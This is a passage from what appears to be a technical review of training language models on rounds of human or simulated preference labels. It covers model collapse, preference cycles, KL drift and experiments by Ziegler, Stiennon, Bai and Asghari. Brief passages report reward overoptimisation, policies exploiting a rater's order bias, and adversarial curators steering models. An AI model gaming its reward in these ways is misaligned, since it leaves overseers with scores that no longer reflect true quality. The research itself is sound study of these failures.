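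$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}\big[e^{r}\big] \ge \mathbb{E}_{t}\big[e^{r}\big] + \frac{K-1}{K}\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t\big[e^{r}\big]}{e^{r_*}}$$

The average reward, measured as $e^r$, keeps rising as long as the answers differ in score, and it rises faster when they differ more. In the limit, only answers with the highest score, $r_*$, remain, in the same proportions relative to one another as in the first model. An answer that the first model never gives cannot appear, even if people would have preferred it.

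Ferbach and colleagues illustrated this with an image generator, using a classifier in place of human judges. In each of ten rounds, the generator produced 50,000 images, and they kept 2,500. When the classifier rewarded images that looked like planes, planes came to dominate. When it rewarded images that it could classify confidently, whatever they showed, the shares of the ten kinds of image also became more and more unequal, because the classifier was more confident about some kinds than others. Human raters could produce the same effect if, for example, they found short answers easier to judge.

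Mixing in other data prevents the takeover. In the example, if half the training data in each round comes from the original model, A's share settles at 59.6%. If only a tenth does, it settles at 88%. Holding A at 70% takes about 30% original data, so the developer's choice of mixture affects the final balance as much as people's preferences do. Ferbach and colleagues found the same with images. When two thirds of the data in each round was real, the shares stayed roughly equal, while the average reward rose at first and then levelled off.

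*Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (Zhao, Fu and Pham, 2025) extends the analysis to raters who disagree and make mistakes. If the share of reference data exceeds $1 - 1/K$, which is half for two samples and three quarters for four, the rounds converge to a single distribution, and a small change in people's scores changes that distribution only a little. A smaller share can also be enough, since the example settles with a tenth. With no reference data the rounds still converge, but a tiny change in preferences can change which distribution they converge to. For instance, A takes over completely if people prefer it 51% of the time, but B does if they prefer A only 49% of the time.

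People's preferences may also change in response to the model. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026) assumes that tastes shift slightly in each round towards what the model currently produces. If the developer trains only on chosen outputs, any answer with distinct features can come to dominate, provided it starts with a large enough lead both in the model and in people's tastes. If the developer adds enough reference data, the process again has a single outcome, regardless of where it starts. If tastes do move like this, approval in each round is a poor measure of progress, because raters would become happier with the model partly through getting used to it.

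### Losing variety by chance

Models can lose variety even when nobody selects among their outputs. Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, describe model collapse, which occurs when each model trains on the previous model's output. Rare kinds of output disappear first, and eventually most of the variety is lost.

Suppose a model gives some answer 1% of the time, and the next model trains on 100 of its samples. The probability that none of them contains the answer is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%. If none does, a model that copies its data exactly will never give that answer again. Other answers become more common by chance, and after enough rounds only one remains. Real models add other errors because they cannot represent every distribution and training does not find the best fit.

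To test this on language, Shumailov and colleagues fine-tuned OPT-125m, a small language model, on Wikipedia text. They had each model continue passages from the training text and trained the next model on the continuations. They measured perplexity, which is how badly a model predicts text, so lower is better. The first model scored 34 on real test text, and later models that saw no original data scored 20 to 28 points worse. When each model also trained on a random 10% of the original data, the damage was minor. The continuations came from beam search, which looks for highly probable text, and this may have sped up the loss of variety.

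Discarding the old data turns out to be a large part of the problem. In the loop that Dong and colleagues describe, new comparisons join a growing pool. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compare replacing data with accumulating it, using a case simple enough to solve exactly. They fit a linear model with $d$ inputs to $T$ data points that contain noise of variance $\sigma^2$. The fitted model labels the next $T$ points, again with noise, and so on. After $n$ fits, the expected test error is

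$$\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times n \quad\text{if new data replaces old,}\qquad \frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}\times\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{1}{i^2} \quad\text{if data accumulates}$$

After ten fits, the error is 10 times that of the first model if new data replaces the old, and 1.55 times if new data is added to the old. With accumulation, the error never exceeds $\pi^2/6$, or about 1.64, times that of the first model, because the noise from fit $i$ affects only a fraction $1/i$ of the pool and the error depends on the square of that fraction.

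Accumulating data also makes the dataset larger, which could by itself explain the advantage. Gerstgrasser and colleagues therefore replaced the old data with new model output equal in size to the accumulated pool. The error still grew without limit, although only as the logarithm of $n$. They saw the same pattern in language models of up to 125 million parameters trained on children's stories. Test loss rose with replacement, though more slowly if the replaced dataset grew, and stayed level or fell with accumulation. For one type of image model, the error rose slowly even with accumulation.

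None of this involves human choice, which Gerstgrasser and colleagues leave to future work. A calculation with answers A and B suggests that accumulating data slows the effects of selection but doesn't stop them. If the developer keeps the original data, adds an equal amount of winning answers each round, and trains on the whole pool, A's share is 69.3% after ten rounds, instead of 99.1%. It reaches about 84% after 100 rounds and keeps rising, because the original data makes up less and less of the pool.

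New judgments add information that the model lacks. In the arithmetic experiments in *Beyond Model Collapse* (2024), a model trained on 10 million unchecked outputs of an earlier model did worse than the earlier model, despite having 50 times as much training data. Accuracy nearly doubled when a perfect checker selected the data. Real checkers make mistakes, however. *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification* (2025) shows that selection helps at first by removing noise, but in the long run the model converges to what the checker treats as correct, including its errors.

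Rounds with human raters should therefore move a model towards what raters can recognise as good. With a letter to a landlord, raters can probably tell whether it is civil, but they may not be able to tell whether its legal claims are correct. If the model has stopped writing a certain kind of letter, people can bring it back by rewriting a draft or contributing a new demonstration, but not by only choosing between two of the model's samples.

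### When preferences form a cycle

The results on selection give every answer a score, so if people prefer A to B and B to C, they must also prefer A to C. A group can violate this even if each member is consistent. Suppose raters compare a polite letter, a firm one and a brief one. A third of raters rank them in that order, a third prefer firm, then brief, then polite, and a third prefer brief, then polite, then firm. Two thirds of raters then prefer polite to firm, two thirds prefer firm to brief, and two thirds prefer brief to polite.

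No letter is best here. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to equal numbers of each comparison gives all three the same score, so the scores don't show the cycle. Training on the winner of two samples does not converge. If the letters' shares of the output start nearly but not exactly equal, they rise and fall in turn. One full rotation takes about 33 rounds, and the swings grow by about 80% with each rotation, until each letter in turn makes up nearly all of the output. A developer who looked at only five or ten rounds would see what looked like steady progress.

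Ye, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *Online Iterative Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with General Preference Model*, avoid scores by treating training as a game between two policies. Each writes a response to the same prompt and tries to have its own preferred, with a KL penalty for moving away from the initial policy $\pi_0$:

$$J(\pi_1,\pi_2) = P(\pi_1 \succ \pi_2) - \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_1\|\pi_0) + \beta D_{\text{KL}}(\pi_2\|\pi_0)$$

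The first player chooses a policy to make $J$ large, and the second chooses one to make it small. At a Nash equilibrium, neither player can gain by changing only their own policy. Ye and colleagues prove that this game has exactly one equilibrium, in which both players use the same policy. If $\pi_0$ produces the three letters equally often, so does the equilibrium policy, and no other policy can beat it more than half the time.

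They also prove that rounds with fresh labels can come close to this policy. As in Xiong and colleagues' method, people compare responses from the best policy so far with responses from a second, more uncertain one. Here, however, the developer fits a preference model instead of a reward model. The preference model predicts the choice between two responses, and the first policy is the equilibrium policy for that model.

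The number of rounds needed, $T$, depends on how often the preference model can still mispredict new comparisons. The number of comparisons needed per round grows roughly as $T/\epsilon^2$. With high probability, at least one of the $T$ policies is then within $\epsilon$ of the equilibrium. If the KL penalty is negligible, raters prefer that policy's responses to any other policy's at least $50\% - \epsilon$ of the time.

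The good policy may not be the last one, so the developer has to find it by validation. The proof also assumes that the developer can compute each equilibrium exactly, that the preference model can represent the true preferences, and that these preferences stay the same throughout.

It is unclear how much preference cycles matter in practice. Ye and colleagues point to evidence of them in human decisions, and suggest that reward models' accuracy of only about 70% is another sign that scores fit preferences badly. But accuracy could be that low without cycles. If people prefer A to B 70% of the time, even a perfect model of their preferences can predict only 70% of their choices between the two.

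### Finding out what has moved

Suppose a developer notices that the model's letters to landlords have become firmer over ten rounds. The policy, the reward model, the raters or the users may have changed. The remedy depends on which of them changed, and the developer can find out by varying one at a time while holding the others fixed.

| What changed | Why letters become firmer | How to check |
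|---|---|---|
| Policy | Training has made firm letters more likely for the same request | Give the first and current policies the same stored prompts |
| Reward model | It now favours firmness, although raters would choose as before | Score stored pairs of letters with the old and new reward models |
| Rater standards | Raters now accept letters that they used to reject | Ask current raters to judge old pairs again |
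| User prompts | More users ask for firm letters | Run the first policy on old and new prompts |

The developer should compare differences between the reward model's scores, not the scores themselves. Only the check on raters needs new human labels, so a developer short of money may want to skip it. Without that check, the developer can't tell a reward model that has learned a real change in raters' standards from one that has gone wrong.

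Rater standards can change for reasons such as new guidelines, new staff or the habituation that Wei and colleagues model. The change can also be deliberate. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) shows that people who choose outputs maliciously can steer the model away from what users want over repeated rounds, and that adding a limited amount of real data does not prevent this.

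### When the KL penalty moves with the policy

Changes in the policy are easy to miss if the KL penalty in each round measures distance from the previous round's policy. Suppose the first model writes polite and firm letters equally often, and raters prefer the firm one 52% of the time. The difference in Bradley-Terry scores is $\log(0.52/0.48) \approx 0.08$. With $\beta = 0.4$, one round multiplies the odds of a firm letter by $e^{0.08/0.4} \approx 1.22$, which raises its share to 55%.

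If the next round measures the penalty from this new policy, it multiplies the odds by 1.22 again. After $t$ rounds,

$$\pi_t(y\mid x) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y\mid x)\,e^{t\,r(x,y)/\beta}$$

which is what a single round would give with $\beta/t$ in place of $\beta$. The share of firm letters is 88% after ten rounds and 98% after 20. Ferbach and colleagues find the same pattern without any explicit penalty: if people choose among a very large number of samples, $t$ rounds of SFT on their choices are equivalent to RLHF with $\beta = 1/t$.

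Each policy is within a KL divergence of 0.005 of the one before, and the ten divergences add up to only about 0.04, but the divergence between the tenth policy and the first is 0.33. Fresh labels do not stop this drift, because raters slightly prefer firm letters in every round.

If the penalty were measured from the first model, the share would stay at 55% as long as the scores stayed the same. Ye and colleagues measure the penalty this way in their experiments and restart every round from the initial model. Wolf and colleagues also test rounds that start from the latest policy, or from a point between it and earlier policies, and measure the penalty from that starting point.

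A fixed reference can also slow improvement. If the first model rarely writes the best kind of letter, the penalty keeps limiting how often the policy writes it, even after raters have repeatedly confirmed that it is better. A developer who lets the reference move for this reason can still record the KL divergence from the first model in every round, which would have revealed the 0.33.

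## Experiments with human raters

In theory, a reward model trained only on a policy's early responses will give inaccurate rewards once the policy has learned to write different ones. Researchers can test this by comparing the results of gathering labels throughout training with those of gathering the same number at the start. The main experiments to do this with human raters date from 2019 to 2022 and used models far less capable than today's.

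The design predates its use on language models. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) trained programs to play Atari games and control simulated robots. Raters watched pairs of clips one or two seconds long and picked the better one. While they did so, the programs kept running and the reward model kept training on all the choices so far.

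Christiano and colleagues also tried a version that collected human comparisons only at the beginning of training, and it performed poorly. On Pong, the policy sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, which produced endlessly repeating volleys. The reward model had captured only part of the goal, probably because an untrained policy constantly misses the ball and almost never wins a point, so early clips show little besides lost points.

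Both versions used the same number of labels (700 for each robot task and 5,500 for each game), but a program, rather than a person, supplied them by always choosing the clip with the higher true score. The early clips also came from a policy that acted at random, whereas a language model can already write sensible text before fine-tuning. The gap could well be smaller for language models.

On Atari games, training on contractors' labels often gave about the same results as training on 40% fewer of the program's labels. One suspected cause was the contractors' uneven pace, which concentrated their labels on a few stretches of play. With a fixed dataset, the raters' pace doesn't affect which clips they judge.

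### The same comparison with language models

In *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) ran the test on text with human raters. They fine-tuned a 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on four tasks. Two tasks were to continue a passage from a book, one in a happy tone and the other with vivid physical description. The other two were to summarise Reddit posts and to summarise news articles. Raters saw four responses and chose the best.

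In the offline runs, all the responses came from the original model. In the online runs, raters first labelled $N_0$ sets of responses from the original model and then moved on to the current policy's. Before the policy could write its $n$th response out of $N$ = 2 million, the number of labels had to reach

$$l(n) = N_0 + (N_{\text{total}} - N_0)\Big(1 - \big(1 - n/N\big)^2\Big)$$

Halfway through training, raters had supplied three quarters of the later labels. Training paused if they fell behind. The reward model was reset 19 times during the run and each time trained for one pass over all the data collected so far, while the policy continued training without a reset.

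| Task | Labels per run | Raters preferred online | Raters preferred offline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy continuations | 5,000 | 50% | 50% |
| Descriptive continuations | 5,000 | 52% | 48% |
| Reddit summaries | 60,000 | 64% | 36% |
| News summaries | 60,000 | 65% | 35% |

Each row covers 1,024 prompts, with the majority of three raters deciding each one. (The paper's introduction gives 71% for Reddit instead of 64%.)

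Ziegler and colleagues suggest that the style tasks showed no difference between online and offline training because they need so little data. Offline policies did about as well with 5,000 labels as with 20,000. The style policies also stayed within a KL divergence of about 6 to 10 from the original model, which limited how much their responses could differ from those the raters had seen.

The online advantage on summaries is less certain than it looks in the table. Repeating runs with human raters was expensive, and Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs vary considerably. On Reddit posts, raters preferred an online policy trained on 30,000 labels to one trained on 60,000 labels 60% of the time. Doubling the labels should not make a policy worse, so a difference of that size can presumably arise by chance. The online advantage is only slightly larger, although it appeared on both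 datasets.

It is also unclear whether the preferred summaries were better. The online policies copied whole sentences 71% of the time for Reddit posts and 98% for news. Raters preferred these summaries to ones written by people, by 96% to 4% on Reddit, but they liked the first three sentences of the post or article even more. Copying keeps a summary accurate, and the offline Reddit policy often got facts wrong. But copying is also quick to check, and Ziegler and colleagues suspected that some raters used it as a shortcut when judging summaries. When picking the best of four responses, the researchers agreed with each other about 60% of the time and with the raters only about 40%, compared with 25% expected from guessing.

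The same pool of raters gave the feedback used to train the policies and judged the results. They preferred the online policy, which shows that it had learned their tastes better, including those the researchers did not share.

### Why labelling moved to batches

Although online labelling gave better results on summaries, Ziegler and colleagues planned to stop using it. Label collection, reward model training and policy training all ran as one system, so a bug in any part broke all of it. Checking the raters was even harder, because by the time the labelling company spotted a careless worker, the reward model might already have trained on that person's choices. The company also mixed in test questions with known answers, but these were built from the original model's responses and became easier to spot as the policy changed.

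An earlier version of the project asked raters for scores from 1 to 10. These scores drifted during training as raters adjusted to the policy's changing output, which is one reason to ask for comparisons instead.

During one overnight run by Ziegler and colleagues, a coding error reversed the sign of both the reward and the KL penalty. Raters had been instructed to give sexually explicit text low ratings, so the policy soon wrote nothing else. Collecting new ratings during training did not correct the problem, because the reversed reward favored whatever raters disliked. Ziegler and colleagues suggest giving raters a way to halt a run.

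These problems also affect how to interpret the comparison. Ziegler and colleagues gathered the offline labels under the same demand for fast turnaround. A developer using only a fixed dataset could take weeks to train raters and discard bad work, but the offline runs did not have that advantage.

For OpenAI's next summarisation project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) sent raters large batches and retrained on all the labels after each one. This was training in rounds with fresh human labels, since raters kept receiving responses from newer policies, though the paper calls it "offline". They switched to this slower form of collection to improve label quality, and they also gave raters detailed instructions, a shared chat room and regular feedback. On one set of summary pairs, raters agreed with researchers 77% of the time, while researchers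 agreed with each other 73% of the time. Because batches and closer supervision were introduced together, it is impossible to tell which helped more.

Stiennon and colleagues also tested the effect of optimising against a reward model that receives no new labels. They trained several policies against one frozen reward model, with progressively weaker KL penalties, and asked raters to compare the results with human-written summaries. A little optimisation improved the summaries, but more made them worse, and eventually the reward model's scores were negatively correlated with the raters' preferences. Researchers use the term overoptimisation for cases where the score keeps rising while true quality falls.

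This shows why a developer might need new labels, but the project did not test whether new labels would fix the problem. The researchers did no matching run on a fixed dataset, and they had no systematic plan for choosing which policies to sample. Only about 23% of the roughly 65,000 comparisons behind the final reward models included a summary from a policy trained by reinforcement learning. The rest used only summaries written by humans or generated by supervised models, including some chosen as the best of several samples.

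The project also checked whether the raters' standards changed. Most batches included some pairs with one summary from a fixed supervised model and one written by a person, and raters chose the model's summary at a roughly constant rate.

### Anthropic's weekly rounds

Bai and colleagues extended the method from summaries to open-ended conversation, using a 52-billion-parameter model. Crowdworkers chatted with the assistant and chose between two possible replies at each turn.

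They worked in rounds because they had too little data about good replies. Most of the early comparisons were between mediocre replies, so the reward model (which they call a preference model) was least reliable at the high scores towards which training pushes the policy. To see the effect, they split their comparisons in half, fitted a reward model to each half and trained a policy against one of the two models. Both models gave the policy similar scores for about the first 150,000 training samples. After that, the model used in training gave it higher scores than the other model did. This gap probably understates the problem, because both halves contained the same kinds of replies and the two models could make the same errors.

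The remedy was a loop, repeated roughly weekly for about five weeks:

1. Train the best policy possible and let crowdworkers talk to it.
2. Add their choices to all the earlier comparisons and train new reward models on the mixture.
3. Train new policies against those reward models, and start again.

Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's replies more alike, and comparing near-duplicates yields little information. Bai and colleagues therefore deployed several policies to crowdworkers at once, taken from different rounds and from different points within a training run. Comparing these policies with each other also let them measure progress.

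The researchers ended up with three sets of helpfulness comparisons. The base set came from a model trained to imitate how it had behaved when its prompt included examples of good conversations. For the second, a reward model trained on the base set picked the best of several replies, usually 16. The third came from the weekly policies.

| Set | Comparisons | Accuracy of the final reward model |
|---|---|---|
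| Base | 44,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 70% |
| Online | 22,000 | 67% |

The final reward model, which was trained on all three sets, gave the online replies the highest average score but was least accurate at telling them apart. Its accuracy may have fallen because good replies are closer together in score, not because the model is failing. Under the Bradley-Terry formula, even a perfect reward model is right 74% of the time when two replies differ in score by 1.05, and 67% of the time when they differ by 0.71.

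People also find such pairs harder to judge. In Stiennon and colleagues' project, researchers agreed with each other about 80% of the time on the easiest pairs, but only 65% of the time when both summaries came from one policy trained by reinforcement learning. Fresh labels are therefore likely to become noisier as a policy improves, and a developer may need more of them to learn the same amount.

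Crowdworkers clearly preferred the online policies to those trained on the first two sets alone, but the comparison was not fair. Online training used about 20% more data, which by Bai and colleagues' estimates should raise the reward model's accuracy by only a fraction of a percentage point. It also used better training settings, including a reward model that could process twice as much of the conversation, and the effect of these settings is harder to estimate.

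### The equal-size test

To remove both advantages, Bai and colleagues trained two new policies. One used a reward model fitted to the base set of about 44,000 comparisons. The other used a reward model fitted to an even mixture of about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three sets. Both runs used identical settings and trained for helpfulness only. Crowdworkers then talked to snapshots of the two policies and clearly preferred the one whose reward model was fitted to the mixture.

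This is good evidence that later data was worth more than additional early data, because the labels came from people, the training sets were the same size, and people did the judging. It is much harder to say why the later data was better.

Only a third of the mixture came from the online policies. Another third came from rejection sampling, and that third may account for much of the gain, or even all of it. A run on base and rejection-sampling data alone would help to separate the two. Bai and colleagues published their helpfulness comparisons, so other researchers could try this without paying for new training labels, though they would still need people to judge the results. (Rejection sampling was itself a kind of second round, with new human labels on replies chosen using the first round's data. On that reading, two thirds of the mixture was fresh.)

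The mixture was also more varied, because its replies came from many models and the base set's came from essentially one. Perhaps any collection of good, varied replies would have worked as well, even if they came from another company's model. The experiment cannot show that the replies had to come from the developer's own policies.

The runs also trained on different prompts. Each used prompts from its own comparisons, plus some written by a language model. A prompt here is the whole conversation up to the next reply, so the mixture's prompts included conversations with better assistants, and the judges were also talking to better assistants. Bai and colleagues found that the difference between stored prompts and live conversations explained a significant part of the gap between the scores their reward model predicted and the scores crowdworkers gave. Some of the mixture's advantage may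 therefore come from training on conversations more like the ones the judges had.

Bai and colleagues expect that the quality of their crowdworkers improved over the project, which would give the later data better labels regardless of which model wrote the replies. On average, crowdworkers agreed with Anthropic's researchers only about 63% of the time.

The two training sets were equal in size, but producing the mixture took far more than 45,000 labels. The reward model that selected the rejection-sampling replies had trained on the full base set, and the online policies came later, when the pool held up to about 140,000 comparisons, including those about harmful replies. A developer who could buy only 45,000 labels in total would have to train the intermediate models on 15,000 and then 30,000, and those models would write worse replies for raters to judge. The test therefore shows what a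 training set of a given size should contain, but it does not measure how much rounds improve a policy per label bought.

The result may not extend to harmlessness either, because the online set contained no comparisons about it. To collect harmlessness data, crowdworkers had tried to provoke the assistant and picked the more harmful reply at each turn. This taught the reward model what to avoid but gave it few examples of a thoughtful answer to a harmful request. Some earlier policies had learned to recommend therapy to users who expressed any displeasure. More rounds with the same instructions would probably still have produced few thoughtful answers, because each conversation continued from the more harmful reply.

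### Later work with people

Collecting preferences in rounds became common practice, including at Meta for its Llama models, but its wide use is not a controlled test of whether it works better. Lambert says developers assume that on-policy preference data is superior. He adds that, as of 2026, no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its developers collected it.

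Some later experiments involved people but addressed different questions. In *Retrospective Learning from Interactions* (2024), a model that handles both images and text played a game in which a person described targets for it to select. After each round, researchers retrained the model on those interactions and redeployed it. A second model inferred from the person's next message whether the last move had been right, so nobody gave explicit labels. The main measure was the success rate in each round's live games, and a rising rate would reflect both fresher data and more data.

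*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) used comparisons from people working under time pressure. Their choices decided whether a reply from the model should replace a flawed demonstration in the SFT dataset, and the model was then retrained from scratch on the revised dataset. This worked better than DPO. The experiment compared two ways of using feedback, so it does not settle whether the feedback needed to be fresh.

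Cost is one reason researchers have turned to simulated raters. *Not All Preference Pairs Are Created Equal* (2024), a study of which responses are worth labelling in each round, adds that human labels may be inconsistent if different people label different batches. Its experiments therefore used a reward model instead of people to label the responses and judge the trained policies, so changes in the raters cannot explain the results. Bai and colleagues could not rule out that explanation.

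## Experiments with simulated raters

The experiments with people suggest that later comparisons can be more useful than early ones, but they don't show how many labels a developer saves by working in rounds. Measuring that requires running several procedures side by side, each with a very large number of labels. Few researchers can pay people for this, so most replace the human raters with a model larger than the policy.

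### What the substitution buys and costs

Dong and colleagues say they used a preference model because open-source projects usually cannot afford human feedback in every round. Asghari and colleagues tested four procedures on up to 200,000 comparisons each, or up to 800,000 in total, not counting any tuning runs. Bai and colleagues collected about 118,000 helpfulness comparisons from people over their whole project.

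A simulated rater also labels comparisons immediately, so one of the four procedures can update the policy after every 64 comparisons, or more than 3,000 times in a full run. Ziegler and colleagues had to pause training whenever their human raters fell behind, even though they used far fewer labels. Because the simulated rater can judge any response at any time, researchers can also see when true quality starts to fall while the scores from the policy's own reward model are still rising.

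"True quality" in these experiments means whatever the simulated rater prefers. The rater is usually a reward model fitted to human choices, so it can misjudge responses unlike those in its training data, but in the simulation its judgments are correct by definition. Its preferences also stay the same in every round, and they cannot form a cycle if it gives each response a score.

Simulated raters have their own biases. Tang and colleagues' preference models were influenced by the order in which they read two responses, even though training had randomised the order, and online training easily exploited this bias. Because Tang and colleagues knew about the bias, they could correct it by having the models judge each pair in both orders and using the difference between the two results.

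### Four procedures with equal numbers of labels

Asghari and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, started every procedure from the same 9-billion-parameter Gemma model, which had already gone through supervised fine-tuning. Their simulated rater was a reward model based on the much larger Gemini 1.5 Pro and trained on real human feedback. The preferred response in each pair was drawn at random using Bradley-Terry probabilities, so the lower-scoring response sometimes won.

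The simulated rater is a large model, chosen so that its preferences would be too complex for the policy to represent fully, as human preferences may be. The training set has 200,000 prompts on subjects such as writing, coding and science, with one comparison for each. Another 1,000 prompts are used for tuning and 1,000 for the final evaluation.

| Procedure | Responses the rater compares | Reward model | Policy |
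|---|---|---|---|
| Offline | Two random samples from the starting policy | Trains on all the comparisons, then stays fixed | Trains afterwards, on random pairs of its own responses |
| Periodic | Two random samples from the latest policy, which changes every 25,600 comparisons | Restarts each round and trains on the whole pool | Restarts each round |
| Online | Two of 16 samples from the current policy, picked at random | Continues training after every 64 comparisons | Continues training after every 64 comparisons |
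| Information-directed exploration | The two of 16 samples whose comparison is most uncertain | As online, with an added estimate of uncertainty | As online |

The offline procedure is RLHF with a frozen reward model, which Tang and colleagues count as online, so it is stronger than its name suggests. Asghari and colleagues also save the policy at regular intervals and keep the version with the highest win rate on the tuning prompts, which protects it from overoptimisation.

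For each batch of 64 prompts, the online procedure works as follows:

1. The policy writes 16 responses to each prompt, and the rater compares two of them, picked at random.
2. The reward model trains on the 64 choices.
3. The updated reward model scores all 16 responses. The policy trains on the pair that the rater saw and on the pair with the highest and lowest scores.
4. The policy writes 16 responses to each of 64 further prompts, which the rater never sees. It trains on the highest and lowest scorers, and on the second-highest and second-lowest.

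This comes to 2,048 responses for every 64 labels. The procedure uses a lot of computation to get more out of each label, which makes sense if labels are the main expense.

Asghari and colleagues also tried updating the policy directly from the choices, without a reward model. This did somewhat better than offline training but much worse than the online procedure. The result fits Swamy and colleagues' suggestion that judging responses is easier to learn than writing them, although here the labels were new as well.

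### Stopping the collapse

Earlier online methods tended to improve for a while and then get much worse. A developer can go back to a policy from before the collapse or delay it with a lower learning rate, but Asghari and colleagues found that both remedies gave up some performance. They changed the update rule instead. For a prompt $X$ and a pair of responses $Y$ and $Y'$, the policy's parameters move in the direction

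$$\Delta\theta = \Big(p(Y \succ Y' \mid X) - \tfrac12 + \epsilon\Big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y\mid X) \;-\; \beta \sum_{\ell} \nabla_\theta D_{\text{KL}}\big(\pi_{\bar\theta}(\cdot\mid X, Y_{<\ell}) \,\|\, \pi_\theta(\cdot\mid X, Y_{<\ell})\big)$$

$p$ is the reward model's estimate of the probability that $Y$ wins, and $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(Y \mid X)$ is the direction of change in the parameters that makes $Y$ more likely. The second term is the KL penalty, summed over the response's tokens. It pulls the policy towards $\pi_{\bar\theta}$, the policy whose parameters are a running average of recent ones. The new part is $\epsilon$, a small positive number that Asghari and colleagues call an "affirmative nudge".

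Suppose the reward model gives the polite letter a 73% chance of beating the threat. The rule applies to the pair in both orders. Without the nudge, it pushes the polite letter up with a weight of 0.23 and the threat down with the same weight. With a nudge of 0.05, the upward weight becomes 0.28 and the downward weight 0.18. The policy still learns which letter is better, but the update reinforces the good one more than it suppresses the bad one.

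Asghari and colleagues show that the nudge prevents the collapse but do not explain why. If responses were drawn at random from the full policy, adding the same constant to every weight would cancel out on average, as equal weights on the policy's own samples do in SPIN. But these responses are sampled from only the five most likely tokens at each step, so adding a positive constant raises the combined probability of those five tokens and lowers that of all the others. One possible explanation is that the nudge stops probability from shifting to text that the policy never samples and the reward model therefore never penalizes.

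### Choosing which pair to label

The exploration procedure keeps this update rule and changes which two of the 16 responses the rater sees. Choosing them requires an estimate of where the reward model's predictions are uncertain.

Asghari and colleagues add 100 pairs of small networks to the reward model, which increase its size by less than 5%. One network in each pair has random weights that never change, and the other trains on the rater's choices. Each pair adjusts the main score differently, giving 100 slightly different reward models. These models tend to agree on comparisons like those in the data, but they disagree on others because the random networks still affect the scores there.

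Sixteen responses make 120 possible pairs. For each pair, 100 models predict the probability that the first response wins, and the procedure sends the rater the pair for which these probabilities vary most. If all 100 models predict 50%, the variance is zero. The rater would be equally likely to choose either response, but another label would provide little information. If half the models predict 90% and half predict 10%, the average is still 50%, but the variance is 0.16, and a label would show which half is closer to the truth.

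In one of the paper's examples, the task is to say whether a remark about drinking water is positive or negative. The pair of responses with the lowest variance was "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", which mean the same thing. The pair with the highest was "positive" and "Neutral.", so the rater had to choose between two different answers. A random draw from 16 responses will often produce a pair like the first, and labeling it adds little information.

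The 100 models substitute for the exact measure of uncertainty that Xiong and colleagues' theory requires. They can choose only among the 16 responses the policy has written, so this kind of exploration cannot find a good response outside that set.

### Where the tenfold saving comes from

With exploration, the policy needed fewer than 20,000 comparisons to reach the win rate that offline training reached with 200,000. The win rate is the probability that the rater prefers the trained policy's response to the starting policy's, averaged over the 1,000 evaluation prompts.

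In the win-rate figure, periodic and online training both do much better than offline training with the same number of labels, and exploration does better still. According to The Weekly Salt's *Efficient Exploration, Reasoning, and Training-Free MTP*, a newsletter review of the work, the two simpler procedures help but do not match exploration. The tenfold saving therefore depends on the whole method, and a developer who trains in rounds but has raters compare random pairs should expect to save less.

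The comparison between online training and exploration is cleaner than the one between offline and online training. Adding exploration leaves the policy update the same and mainly changes which pairs the rater sees. (The reward model also gets a larger final part, but Asghari and colleagues found that this didn't help the other procedures.) Moving from offline to online training makes the labels fresh, but it also adds the nudge and trains the policy on the best and worst of 16 responses instead of on random pairs. Those two other changes could produce some of the gain even with old labels.

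Periodic training comes closer to isolating the effect of fresh labels, because it follows the offline recipe and changes only which policy writes the responses. It is identical to offline training until it has collected 25,600 comparisons, so it has no advantage at 20,000 labels, where the main comparison is made. Its advantage appears later, and at 200,000 comparisons it has completed seven rounds. This supports the result of Anthropic's equal-size test with human raters, and here every procedure had the same total budget.

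In another experiment, exploration added much less. Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Data-dependent Exploration for Online Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, ran three rounds of online DPO on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, and a reward model of similar size served as the rater. Their method adds a bonus to the DPO loss that encourages kinds of response that earlier comparisons covered poorly. After three rounds, the win rate on prompts like those used in training was 74.1% with the bonus and 72.5% with plain online DPO. On a more general set of prompts, it was 92.8% with the bonus and 91.2% without. Both gains were less than half of what the third round of plain online DPO added, which was 5.9 points on the first set and 4.1 on the second.

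The difference in results may come from how the two methods explore. Asghari and colleagues pick the most informative of 120 pairs and update their uncertainty estimates thousands of times. Zhang and colleagues change what the policy tends to write, and have only three rounds to do it. Neither experiment shows which of these differences matters most, but the contrast is a reason not to expect a tenfold saving from exploration in general.

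### From tenfold to a thousandfold

Asghari and colleagues also project that their method would need only a thousandth as many labels as offline training once it had a million of them. To get this figure, they fit a curve of the same form to the results for exploration and for offline training:

$$w(n) = 1 - \tfrac12\Big(\frac{n}{a}\Big)^{-b}$$

Here $w$ is the win rate after $n$ labels. The constant $a$ is the number of labels at which the curve passes 50%, and $b$ determines how fast it then approaches 100%. To find the saving, take the win rate that exploration reaches with $n$ labels and ask how many labels, $m$, offline training needs to reach it. Setting the two curves equal gives

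$$\Big(\frac{n}{a_{\text{exp}}}\Big)^{-b_{\text{exp}}} = \Big(\frac{m}{a_{\text{off}}}\Big)^{-b_{\text{off}}}, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{m}{n} \;\propto\; n^{\,b_{\text{exp}}/b_{\text{off}}\,-\,1}$$

If exploration has the larger $b$, the saving keeps growing with the number of labels, $n$. For the saving to rise from 10 to 1,000 as $n$ goes from 20,000 to a million, $b_{\text{exp}}$ has to be about 2.2 times $b_{\text{off}}$.

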